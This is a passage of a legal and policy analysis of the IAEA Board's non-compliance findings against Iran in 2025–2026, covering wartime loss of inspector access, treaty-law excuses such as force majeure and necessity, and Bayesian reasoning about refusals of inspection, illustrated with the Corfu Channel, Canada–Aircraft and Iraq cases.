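In paragraph 4, the Board found under Article 19 that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, a finding it had not made about Iran in 2005. This is compatible with the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 that Iran's *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities, because Article 19 also covers undeclared material. The IAEA could vouch for the declared stock and still not know what had happened to the rest.

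The Board listed the many chances it had given Iran to explain itself, but did not mention the favourable conclusion for 2024. As with North Korea in 1993, the public text does not show whether the Board weighed the evidence that favoured the state.

Paragraph 5 concerns the Security Council. In 2005, the Board relied on its own judgement that there was an "absence of confidence" in Iran's programme. In 2025, it relied on the Director General's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. That ground alone would also apply to many states that nobody suspects. The Board narrowed it by referring to the May assessment, in which the Director General could not give that assurance because Iran had not helped to resolve specific questions.

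The Board put off its report to the Council. The sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). The Board described the report as "required under" Article XII.C but only "provided for in" Article 19. It had drawn nearly the same distinction in 1993, which is further evidence against Carlson's reading of "may" in Article 19.

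Iran also had a clearer way out than it had in 2005, when nobody could say what would restore confidence. Under paragraph 9, if Iran supplied the information and access and the IAEA verified it, the IAEA could declare the issues no longer outstanding and the Board would have no more need to act. (Paragraph 10 is vaguer, and asks for "all steps deemed necessary" by the IAEA and the Board.)

The Board left one alleged breach out of its non-compliance finding. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran suspended the rule in February 2021, saying it was a voluntary part of the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted it in 2003 and could not change it alone, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The IAEA has the better argument, since Iran accepted the rule twelve years before the deal. The Board reminded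 Iran of the obligation but based the finding, in paragraph 3, only on the undeclared locations.

### Iran's case

Iran answered the May assessment in an 18-page note, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which stressed that the IAEA had never reported a diversion in Iran and had inspected it heavily. In 2024, Iran received 493 of the 682 inspections in states with safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. These figures are good evidence of cooperation at declared plants, and the Board should have acknowledged them under Article 19, but they don't resolve questions about places that Iran never declared.

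Iran also argued that the Board had closed all questions about its past in December 2015. In the Arms Control Association's article, Davenport replied that the IAEA was trying to account for nuclear material, not reopening its inquiry into weapons work. Iran could say where the uranium had gone without confessing to an old weapons programme. This reply fits the case of Turquzabad well, where Iran removed the containers in 2018. It fits less well with the passages on neutron sources and implosion tests, which return to the subject of the closed inquiry, although the Board had asked for an assessment of past as well as present issues.

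Iran's objection to the sources is stronger. It said the assessment relied on "fabricated" information from Israel, an enemy outside the NPT that had killed Iranian scientists. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, reported that much of the assessment relied on evidence from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A hostile government has a motive to forge documents or pass on only the damaging ones.

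The IAEA's best answer is that it tested some of the information it had received. Its own inspectors collected the particles and saw bunkers at Marivan that matched the photographs. They may have used Israeli information to decide where to look, but it did not determine what they found. Particles cannot show what an explosive test was for, however, so the claims about weapons work depend more on documents that outsiders cannot check.

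Iran also complained that several allegations were new to it, including those about the neutron sources and the "structured" programme. If that is true, the IAEA should have asked Iran about them before publishing its conclusions. But the Board's finding concerned cooperation since 2019, and the IAEA had sent its main questions about the locations that year.

Iran called the Board's pressure political because it came from the United States, which had left the 2015 deal, and from three European governments, which Iran accused of not keeping their side of it. The sponsors replied that a legal obligation "cannot be subject to separate political considerations". Davenport agreed that Iran had violated its obligations but advised against a vote while Iran and the United States were negotiating. The timing was a political choice, as it had been in 2005. That is a reason to question whether the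 vote was wise, but it doesn't change whether Iran had answered the IAEA's questions.

The sabotage claim is the most important part of Iran's defence because, if it is true, Iran might be unable to explain the particles however hard it tried. In 2022, the IAEA reported that Iran had given no evidence for the claim. Iran later said it had found new clues and had shown "substantive traces" of sabotage to the head of the IAEA's safeguards department on 28 May 2025, three days before the assessment. It said it would provide supporting documents later.

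An innocent government could struggle to prove that someone had planted a few specks of uranium, so the lack of proof should not count for much. Iran's changing account is a stronger reason to doubt the sabotage claim. In 2022, Iran suggested sabotage at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, but a year later it attributed the particles at Marivan to mining equipment. Sabotage would also not explain why Iran left questions unanswered for years, or why the buildings at Marivan were demolished just after the IAEA reported its findings at Turquzabad.

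If evidence of sabotage did emerge, Iran's failure to give a credible source for the particles would no longer be a fair ground for finding it non-compliant, but its failure to answer letters still would be. The Board listed both as "failures" to cooperate without saying how much each counted, so its finding is sounder for the questions Iran ignored than for those it answered badly.

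## When the inspected state says that war prevents access

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, IAEA inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but they cancelled when Israel began its attack on Iran that day. They have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Until then, the Board's doubts about Iran had come from Iran's own conduct, but many of its later doubts arose from other governments' bombing.

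### How inspectors lost access twice

Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its June 2026 report. Iran is therefore right to argue, in *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), that it did not start the interruption.

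On 2 July, however, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In Cairo on 9 September, he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones.

By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the Board, but not to the bombed ones. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, is therefore wrong to write that they have visited only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. The IAEA reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

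Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped inspecting for a second time. Iran reported attacks on Natanz and Bushehr, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Iran counts at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between June 2025 and early April 2026.

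Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final deal would decide what happened to the enriched uranium, possibly by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The IAEA repeatedly gave notice of inspections at two undamaged sites in Tehran (a research reactor and the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory), but Iran did not let the inspectors in.

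The fighting therefore explains the loss of access for some weeks in 2025 and again in 2026. For much of the remaining time, inspectors were ready to go but Iran did not admit them.

### What a broken chain of knowledge costs

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It says it has since lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. Inspectors measure the material once, then rely on seals, cameras and repeated checks to show that nobody has moved or altered it. Without an unbroken record, they cannot rely on the old measurement to establish what is there now.

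Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, they had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. Installing new cameras now would not fill this gap in the record, because inspectors would first have to find the uranium and measure it again.

Even a full measurement might not settle the matter. Suppose inspectors found all but 42 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The missing uranium would be less than a tenth of the stock but would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. It could be under rubble, dispersed by an explosion or in a hidden store. The longer inspectors wait, the harder it may be to tell these possibilities apart.

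Article 11 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) ends safeguards on nuclear material once the IAEA determines that it has become "practically irrecoverable". Iran would therefore not have to show inspectors uranium that the bombs had destroyed, but the IAEA would need evidence before making that determination.

For 2025, unlike 2024, the IAEA drew no conclusion about the declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify. It was right to withhold a conclusion regardless of who caused the gap in verification, as it was in Ukraine's case. The dispute is over whether the gap should also be treated as Iran's failure.

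### The special report

The IAEA wants a written account as well as access. Article 68 of Iran's agreement, which follows the model text, requires a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads the state to believe that it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit. It also requires one if the containment around material has changed unexpectedly, so that someone could have removed the material without authorisation. The bombing of a uranium store could easily meet both conditions.

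On 7 November 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it owed such a report on the bombed facilities and their material, and had also promised one in Cairo. The agency followed up with its warning letter of 29 January 2026.

Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that carrying out the safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

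Four days later, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. It asked to verify the material there. Iran repeated its position and said that both the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had been attacked. The IAEA then offered to begin with the plant's design information, which its staff could examine in an office in Tehran without visiting the site. The war began ten days later.

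Iran argues that its safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. That is true of inspections, since the agreement has no provisions for inspecting a plant that may be bombed again. But the lack of wartime rules is a poor reason for withholding the special report, because Article 68 applies precisely when something has gone badly wrong. Iran may not know how much uranium survived, but it could report what it knows and what it has been unable to check.

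### Iran's legal case

Iran set out its fullest argument in notes to the IAEA in November 2026. One of them, a reply to Grossi's report of 13 November, appeared in Persian on the site of the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency. In that note, Iran says its safeguards duties remain in force. It claims a right under international law to suspend them but says it has never done so. It also denies ever having relied on the law of July 2025 as a reason for not performing them.

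Iran instead distinguishes between having a duty and being able to carry it out. It says it has postponed normal safeguards temporarily and in good faith because obstacles outside its control have made some measures objectively impossible.

Grossi's standard reply, that Iran cannot suspend the agreement, therefore does not address much of the argument. Even if the duty still exists, different rules determine whether Iran has an excuse for failing to perform it. The reply also overstates the general law, which permits suspension in a few narrow cases.

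The law of treaties governs whether the duty continues. Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party can end a treaty if something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If performance is only temporarily impossible, the party may suspend the treaty. Iran never ratified the convention, and the convention covers only treaties between states, so the rule would bind Iran and the IAEA only as customary law.

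In 1997, the International Court of Justice left little room for such claims when it ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Hungary argued that the project had become impossible, but the Court disagreed, partly because the treaty already let both countries negotiate adjustments. Iran's agreement also provides for consultation, and the Cairo agreement was such an adjustment. The bombing also left most of Iran's declared facilities standing, so it did not destroy the object of the agreement.

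The law of state responsibility covers when a state is excused for not performing a duty that still binds it. The usual reference is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 23, force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance "materially impossible". A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it.

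The standard for force majeure is high. In 1990, an arbitral tribunal ruled on France's early removal of two agents from a Pacific island, where they were serving time for sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. It held that force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, and that greater difficulty or burden is not enough. In February, Iran used the word "impracticable", which suggests difficulty, but by November it was claiming impossibility.

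Iran's security argument fits better under necessity, the subject of Article 25 in the same set. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against grave and imminent danger, and if doing so does not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation. Iran could argue with some force that the danger was real, since the second war began 26 days after its February letter. Iran would find it harder to show that refusing every inspector and withholding every report was the only way to protect itself, or that other states had no essential interest in knowing where the uranium was.

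Both excuses last only as long as the conditions behind them, and the state that claims one has to justify it. Iran therefore bears the burden of persuasion on its excuse, even if nobody has shown that it diverted anything. Iran or the IAEA could ask arbitrators to decide whether the excuse is valid, but the arbitrators could not review the Board's Article 19 finding.

### Bombed sites, undamaged sites and paperwork

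Iran's claim that war prevents access covers facilities in very different situations. The table sorts Iran's 22 declared facilities by what happened to them. Information on their condition comes from the IAEA's June 2026 report, and information on later access comes from Tabnak's text of the November report.

| Declared facilities | Number | Inspection since the war of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
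| Bombed in June 2025, contained nuclear material | 7 | None |
| Bombed in June 2025, reactor under construction without nuclear material | 1 | None |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran says came under attack | 1 | None |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant, undamaged in June 2025 | 3 units | Visits in June, September and October 2026 |
| Other facilities undamaged in June 2025 | 10 | None |

Iran's case is strongest for the bombed sites. No inspector could work there during the attacks, and nobody had a procedure ready for measuring uranium in a bombed plant. The pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported Grossi as saying on 18 November 2026 that the Cairo agreement dealt with site safety and the risk of contamination. Iran ended that agreement in response to a Board resolution, so the bombing did not force it to end the agreed procedures.

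Grossi added that Iran had since changed its emphasis and now said inspectors could not return without a wider political deal. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that week that Iran would give no access until its conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. According to the newspaper, Iran's terms for ending the war include the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen assets. Iran is therefore not claiming that access is impossible, since it offers access in return for financial concessions.

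The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the Board on 19 November that Grossi had repeatedly found "no current technical reason" why inspectors could not enter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels also suggest that Iran could at least reach the entrance.

Security reasons matter as well as technical ones. According to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, Iran asked IAEA members whether demands to inspect the bombed sites could have any purpose other than gathering intelligence for a new attack. An inspector's report would show what the last attack missed. Iran therefore has grounds for its fear, and they justify negotiating over how inspectors enter and what they record, but not refusing access indefinitely.

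War is a much weaker defence for denying access to the ten other undamaged facilities. Inspectors visited many such sites in the autumn of 2025, after the first war, so bombing elsewhere had not made inspections impossible. Iran also admitted inspectors to Bushehr only weeks after reporting attacks there. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspections there reveal little that Iran might want to protect. That may explain why Iran chose to admit inspectors there, but it does not show that inspecting the research reactor in Tehran would be more dangerous.

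In its June paper, Iran claimed that the Director General's report confirmed access to every undamaged facility the IAEA had asked to visit. But the June report describes only the visit to Bushehr and says that inspectors had no access to any other declared facility in that period. Iran's claim would have been more accurate in November 2025.

The refusals also matter for the older questions about Iran. The IAEA cannot tell whether anyone is reprocessing material at the Tehran reactor or the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. The uranium metal in the IAEA's unresolved calculation came from that laboratory.

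Iran can send accounts and design information without letting anyone into a damaged building. According to the June report, it had sent none on the status of any declared facility except Bushehr, not even the ten undamaged ones. Force majeure cannot explain the missing paperwork, because Iran has sent the IAEA letters and long legal notes throughout.

The serious objection is that a letter can also help an attacker. In November 2025, the Board asked for reports on the uranium stock's quantities, enrichment levels and "locations". Those reports go to all 35 Board members, including the United States, and the IAEA made its June report public within a week. According to Iran's paper, President Trump said of the nuclear material on 7 June 2026 that "we'll take it out and destroy it". The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

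Iran's agreement reduces this risk but does not remove it. Article 5 obliges the IAEA to protect confidential information but lets it give the Board specific information about safeguards where necessary. Under Article 8(c), Iran can ask inspectors to examine sensitive design information in Iran without sending them a copy. According to The Business Times, Grossi wrote to Iran in November that his staff would try to protect Iran's information. Iran could fairly insist that any document for the Board omit the location of its uranium, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the routine accounts of an undamaged laboratory.

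### Whether the Board weighed the cause

The IAEA's Board passed a resolution on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, that did not mention the attacks. The Board deeply regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance", and counted the missing information and access for *declared* material as part of that failure. It repeated that the IAEA was unable to verify non-diversion under Article 19, and called it essential and urgent that Iran supply complete inventories, design information and all the access the IAEA required.

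The Article 19 finding is true whether Iran or Israel is to blame for the gap. But the Board also owed Iran a reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A year was ample time to send accounts for undamaged facilities, but it was less generous for the bombed ones because a second war took up part of it.

The cause of missing access matters more when the Board describes it as part of a breach. In June 2025, the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to cooperate over undeclared locations. A year later, without making a separate finding, it added the loss of access to declared uranium to Iran's failure to remedy that breach. Iran's failure to cooperate began years before the bombing, but the loss of access began with it, and the Board should have said how much of that loss Iran could have avoided.

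The Secretariat paid more attention to the circumstances than the Board did. In his June report, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and cited General Conference resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter and international law. The Board could have done the same without withdrawing any of its demands.

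Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that on 9 September Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under continuing aggression. The Board voted that day to have its resolutions reported to the Security Council. In October, Grossi wrote to Iran that the 2025 and 2026 resolutions were about how Iran applied safeguards, including possible undeclared material that the IAEA had identified since 2020. That supports the referral, because the Board had a reason for it unrelated to the war. It does not explain why the Board also cited the bombed stock without mentioning that it had been bombed.

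Iran objects especially to the role of the United States, which bombed the facilities and then drafted a resolution about the missing access. The complaint reflects an old legal principle, which the Permanent Court of International Justice applied in the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1927, that a party cannot rely on another's failure to perform an obligation if its own illegal act prevented the performance. If the attacks were illegal, this would be a strong answer to the United States, but a weaker one to the IAEA, which did not bomb the facilities and to which Iran owes its reports.

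The Board also has to consider how its approach would affect future cases. If it always counts lost access against the inspected state, a hostile government can create evidence of non-compliance by bombing a safeguarded plant. But if it never does, a state that has been attacked can keep inspectors out for as long as anyone threatens it. The Board could avoid both results by reporting the whole gap as an inability to verify, and treating as a breach only the state's failure to do what it could have done despite the war. For Iran, that would include the accounts it did not send and most of its refusals to admit inspectors to undamaged sites. Deciding whether there was a breach at the bombed sites would require a finding about when safe access became possible and what Iran did to arrange it.

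Grossi has proposed something similar. He told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), but also suggested returning to the Cairo agreement and offered to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns. In November, he urged gradual technical steps that would not depend on a political deal. Iran promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, but said that talks on inspections could not proceed under threat of attack.

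On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the NPT, according to The Insider. Under Article 26, Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran is a party to the treaty. If Iran left, inspectors would lose the legal right to the access they are now asking for.

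## When refusal of access is evidence of a violation

When a state refuses to let inspectors search, the refusal may be evidence of what they would have found. The strength of that evidence depends as much on how likely an innocent government would be to refuse as on how likely a guilty one would be. If something other than the state prevented the search, an observer has no reason to change his estimate of the chance that the state is hiding something.

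### The arithmetic of a refusal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds of a violation after the refusal = odds before it × (chance that a violator refuses ÷ chance that a compliant state refuses)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

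Suppose an observer puts the chance of a violation at 10%, and thinks that 80% of violators and 20% of compliant states would refuse a visit. Among 1,000 such states, 80 of the 100 violators would refuse, and so would 180 of the 900 compliant states. Violators would then account for 80 of the 260 refusals, or about 31%. A refusal therefore raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 31%, because violators are four times as likely to refuse, but most of the states that refuse are still compliant.

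Now suppose the state fears an attack, and 60% of compliant states in its position would refuse. The same refusal then raises the chance of a violation only from 10% to about 13%. Even if every violator refused, the chance would rise only to about 16%. An observer who asks only whether a violator would refuse will therefore overestimate how strongly the refusal suggests a violation.

The starting estimate matters just as much. In this table, 80% of violators refuse throughout.

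| Chance of a violation before the refusal | After it, if 20% of compliant states refuse | After it, if 60% of compliant states refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |

Two governments can agree on everything about a refusal and still reach opposite conclusions because one already distrusted the state. Carlson thinks a finding of diversion requires diversion to be more likely than not. An observer who initially put the probability of diversion at 10% could meet that standard on a refusal alone only if violators were more than nine times as likely to refuse as compliant states.

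Repeated refusals add less evidence of a violation than they seem to. If a violator were four times as likely as a compliant party to refuse each request, and the refusals were independent, three refusals would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 88%. But one policy or one fear often explains all three, and then the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

Anyone who counts refusal as evidence of a violation must also count agreement to a visit as evidence against one. With the 80% and 20% refusal rates, agreement lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 10% to about 3% before inspectors have looked at anything.

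### What makes a refusal telling

A refusal is strong evidence when compliant states would rarely refuse. Several conditions make that more likely.

A refusal of access is evidence of a violation only if the state controls the information inspectors want. If it has lost the records, or never had them, it will fail to produce them whether or not it is guilty, so an observer can infer nothing from the failure. Inspectors also have less need to infer anything from a refusal if they can get the same information from satellites or a supplier's files.

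For a refusal to be strong evidence of a violation, the state also has to know that it owes the access. Some governments turn away inspectors on principle when no rule requires them to grant access, and they may have nothing to hide. Many states have no Additional Protocol in force, so their refusal of a visit that only a protocol would require is weak evidence against them. A refusal is also weak evidence if the request was vague or the state had good reason to dispute its legal basis.

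The more burdensome a request for access is, the more compliant states will refuse it. Sending an old ledger to Vienna is easy, so a state that won't do it invites suspicion. But opening a missile base is a heavy burden even for a government with no nuclear secrets there, so refusing is weaker evidence of a violation.

Finally, there must be no good innocent reason for refusing. Fear of attack is one such reason, which is why Iran's refusals at bombed sites are weaker evidence than its refusals at undamaged ones. Inspectors can test an innocent reason by offering a form of access that addresses it. If a state says it is protecting military secrets, inspectors can let it cover equipment unrelated to nuclear material. Suppose only 15% of threatened but compliant states would refuse this protected visit, while 75% of violators still would. A refusal would then raise the chance of a violation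 from 10% to 36%, compared with 13% for a refusal of the ordinary visit. North Korea received such an offer in 1993, which made its continued refusal stronger evidence of a violation.

These rates can all change. If refusing access carries heavier consequences, innocent governments will refuse less often, making refusal stronger evidence of guilt. But a violator may also admit inspectors to a site it has cleaned, which would make access weaker evidence of innocence.

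### Two judgments on missing evidence

Courts reason about withheld evidence without assigning percentages, as the International Court of Justice (1949) did in the *Corfu Channel* case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a recently laid minefield in the same place. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid it, so it argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or had at least known about them.

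The Court found no evidence for the first claim and too little for the second. A witness said he had seen men loading mines onto Yugoslav ships, but the Court held that such a serious charge required more certainty. The Court then had to consider what Albania knew.

The Court held that a state's control of its territory, on its own, "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". But because an outside state often cannot get direct proof from inside another's borders, the Court allowed the victim state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

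Albania had watched the channel so closely that it had fired on passing ships. The minelayers must have come within about 500 metres of the coast, and the Court's experts estimated that the work took at least two hours. The experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. Albania's later conduct also suggested that it had known about the mines. It had protested against the British minesweeping without complaining that anyone had mined its waters, and it held no inquiry. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

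Zoričić, one of the dissenting judges, thought Albania's attitude was poor evidence because its government was new and had no experience of international practice. In terms of the formula, he was questioning how likely an innocent Albania was to behave the same way. His objection was sensible for the evidence about Albania's protests, but weaker for the evidence of the boat.

The United Kingdom had also withheld evidence. The Court asked for the orders given to the British warships, and the British agent refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed. It knew how the ships had behaved, and none had opened fire even after two struck mines. A navy would also want to keep such orders secret whether or not they were incriminating, although the Court did not give that as its reason.

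The United Kingdom was also not entitled to take evidence just because it was hard to get. The British had swept the minefield against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania's failure to carry out its duties was an extenuating circumstance.

The other judgment concerns an outright refusal to answer a tribunal. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard a complaint by Brazil that Canada had subsidised exports of regional aircraft. One issue was whether Canada's export credit agency had given buyers better terms than they could get on the market. The panel that first heard the case asked Canada for the terms of one deal, with the airline ASA, and Canada refused.

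Canada argued that Brazil first had to make a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a panel may need the information to decide whether such a case exists. Canada also said that the rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate, but it had proposed most of them itself and later joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use the same ones. Comparing an excuse with the party's own conduct is a good way to test it, since a party really worried about confidentiality would be unlikely to ask for a protection it believed did not work.

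The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer, and that if a party refuses, a panel may infer that the withheld information would have hurt that party. It described this inference as an ordinary conclusion from the facts, not a punishment. It also distinguished the inference, which changes how likely a claim is, from the burden of proof.

Several facts made Canada's refusal telling. Nothing suggested that the information did not exist, was irrelevant or was unavailable to Canada. The public could not get it, and Canada's justifications for refusing had failed. The panel still declined to infer a subsidy, because Brazil had not tried to show that ASA received better terms than the market offered. The WTO judges wrote that they might well have decided differently, but they let the panel's decision stand, so Canada won the point. This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which even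 a telling refusal leaves a weakly supported claim some way short of proof.

The WTO's subsidies agreement contains a further safeguard. In some disputes, panels "should" draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate, but they must first consider a designated official's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the party tried to meet them. The IAEA's Board must give a state a reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but its rules do not provide for such an adviser.

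### Iraq: missing weapons and missing records

Some of Iraq's early obstruction was good evidence of what it was hiding, although Iraq is also an obvious warning against adverse inference. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, under international supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried out the inspections alongside the IAEA. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, later compiled the history in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003).

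In June 1991, Iraq blocked inspectors at two sites and removed forbidden equipment, which the IAEA later recovered. Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons programme and converted its main production plant to civilian use to disguise it. In July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. Anyone who had taken the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons work would have been right. The inference was reasonable because Iraq held the evidence, the Council's demand was explicit, and Iraq was most likely hiding weapons because it wanted to keep them.

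In the summer of 1991, however, Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons without telling the inspectors. It said it did this to remove items that would "complicate matters", and that it had destroyed most of the documents as well. UNSCOM could not work out how much chemical and biological agent Iraq had disposed of, or when.

UNSCOM had reason to doubt Iraq's claim that it had no more records. In August 1995, Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of previously withheld documents from his chicken farm.

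Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002, the UN Security Council declared in *Resolution 1441* (2002) that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, in particular through its failure to cooperate with inspectors. The Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and 30 days to make a full declaration. False statements or omissions in that declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Iraq could therefore be in breach for failing to cooperate even if it had no weapons left.

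By early 2003, inspectors in Iraq lacked evidence more than access. Iraq's declaration in December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information in the parts about forbidden weapons. Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) that inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites. All were without notice, and Iraq had almost always given access promptly.

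One Iraqi document suggested that Iraq had failed to account for about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to assume that Iraq still had the agent, but said he could not exclude the possibility. He said Iraq should hand over the agent if it existed, or provide credible evidence that it did not.

UNMOVIC went into much more detail in March 2003. It grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters and suggested what Iraq could do about each. The suggestions followed from a Council requirement that UNMOVIC thought was meant to protect Iraq from a "moving of the goalposts". UNMOVIC wrote that the onus was "clearly on Iraq" to provide information about the years without inspectors. It had found no sign of forbidden chemical or biological activity in that period.

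Suppose that an observer remembered Iraq's past lies and put the chance of remaining stockpiles at 50%. If Iraq still had them, the chance that it would fail to account for them was perhaps 90%. If it had secretly destroyed them and kept poor records, the chance was perhaps 80%. With these invented numbers, the gap in the records should have raised his estimate only from 50% to about 53%, because a gap was likely either way. If he also thought that inspectors had an even chance of finding some trace of any stockpiles, their failure to find one should have lowered his estimate to 36%. UNMOVIC warned that mobile and underground facilities were hard to find, so the true chance of detection may have been lower.

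Some of the evidence was also very hard for Iraq to produce. Iraq proposed ways to measure the chemicals and anthrax it said it had destroyed, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could work out how much had gone into the ground years earlier. Iraq did supply the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemicals. Some potential witnesses refused to be interviewed unless an official was present or they could record the conversation. Their refusals are poor evidence about weapons, since a scientist living under a dictatorship could fear talking privately with inspectors even if he had nothing to reveal.

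Iraq may also have had a reason to leave some doubt. Officials told UNSCOM that they had seen weapons of mass destruction as a way to counter Iran, which had more people and resources. A government that thought this could want its enemies to believe it was still armed after it had disarmed. That would make it harder to tell from Iraq's behaviour whether it was complying.

The inspectors did find one clear violation. Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 km, 33 km beyond the limit, and it began destroying these missiles when UNMOVIC told it to. But Iraq had itself declared the missile, so the inspectors did not infer the violation from missing evidence.

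After the American-led invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The Independent quoted the group's report as saying that searchers had found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq's account of the destruction had been broadly true, although Iraq could not prove it.

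The governments that distrusted Saddam Hussein were partly right. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). Duelfer attributed the American misjudgement partly to a lack of contacts and intelligence sources inside Iraq. The governments had relied on a well-founded suspicion that Saddam wanted the weapons instead of evidence that he had them.

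A long list of unresolved issues can be misleading, as inspections in Iraq showed. As of December 1998, the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues with Iraq's nuclear programme. UNSCOM had a much harder time accounting for the other weapons programmes, as the Arms Control Association noted. Both dealt with the same government, so the number of open questions depended partly on how easily inspectors could reconstruct each programme and was not a reliable measure of how much Iraq was still hiding.

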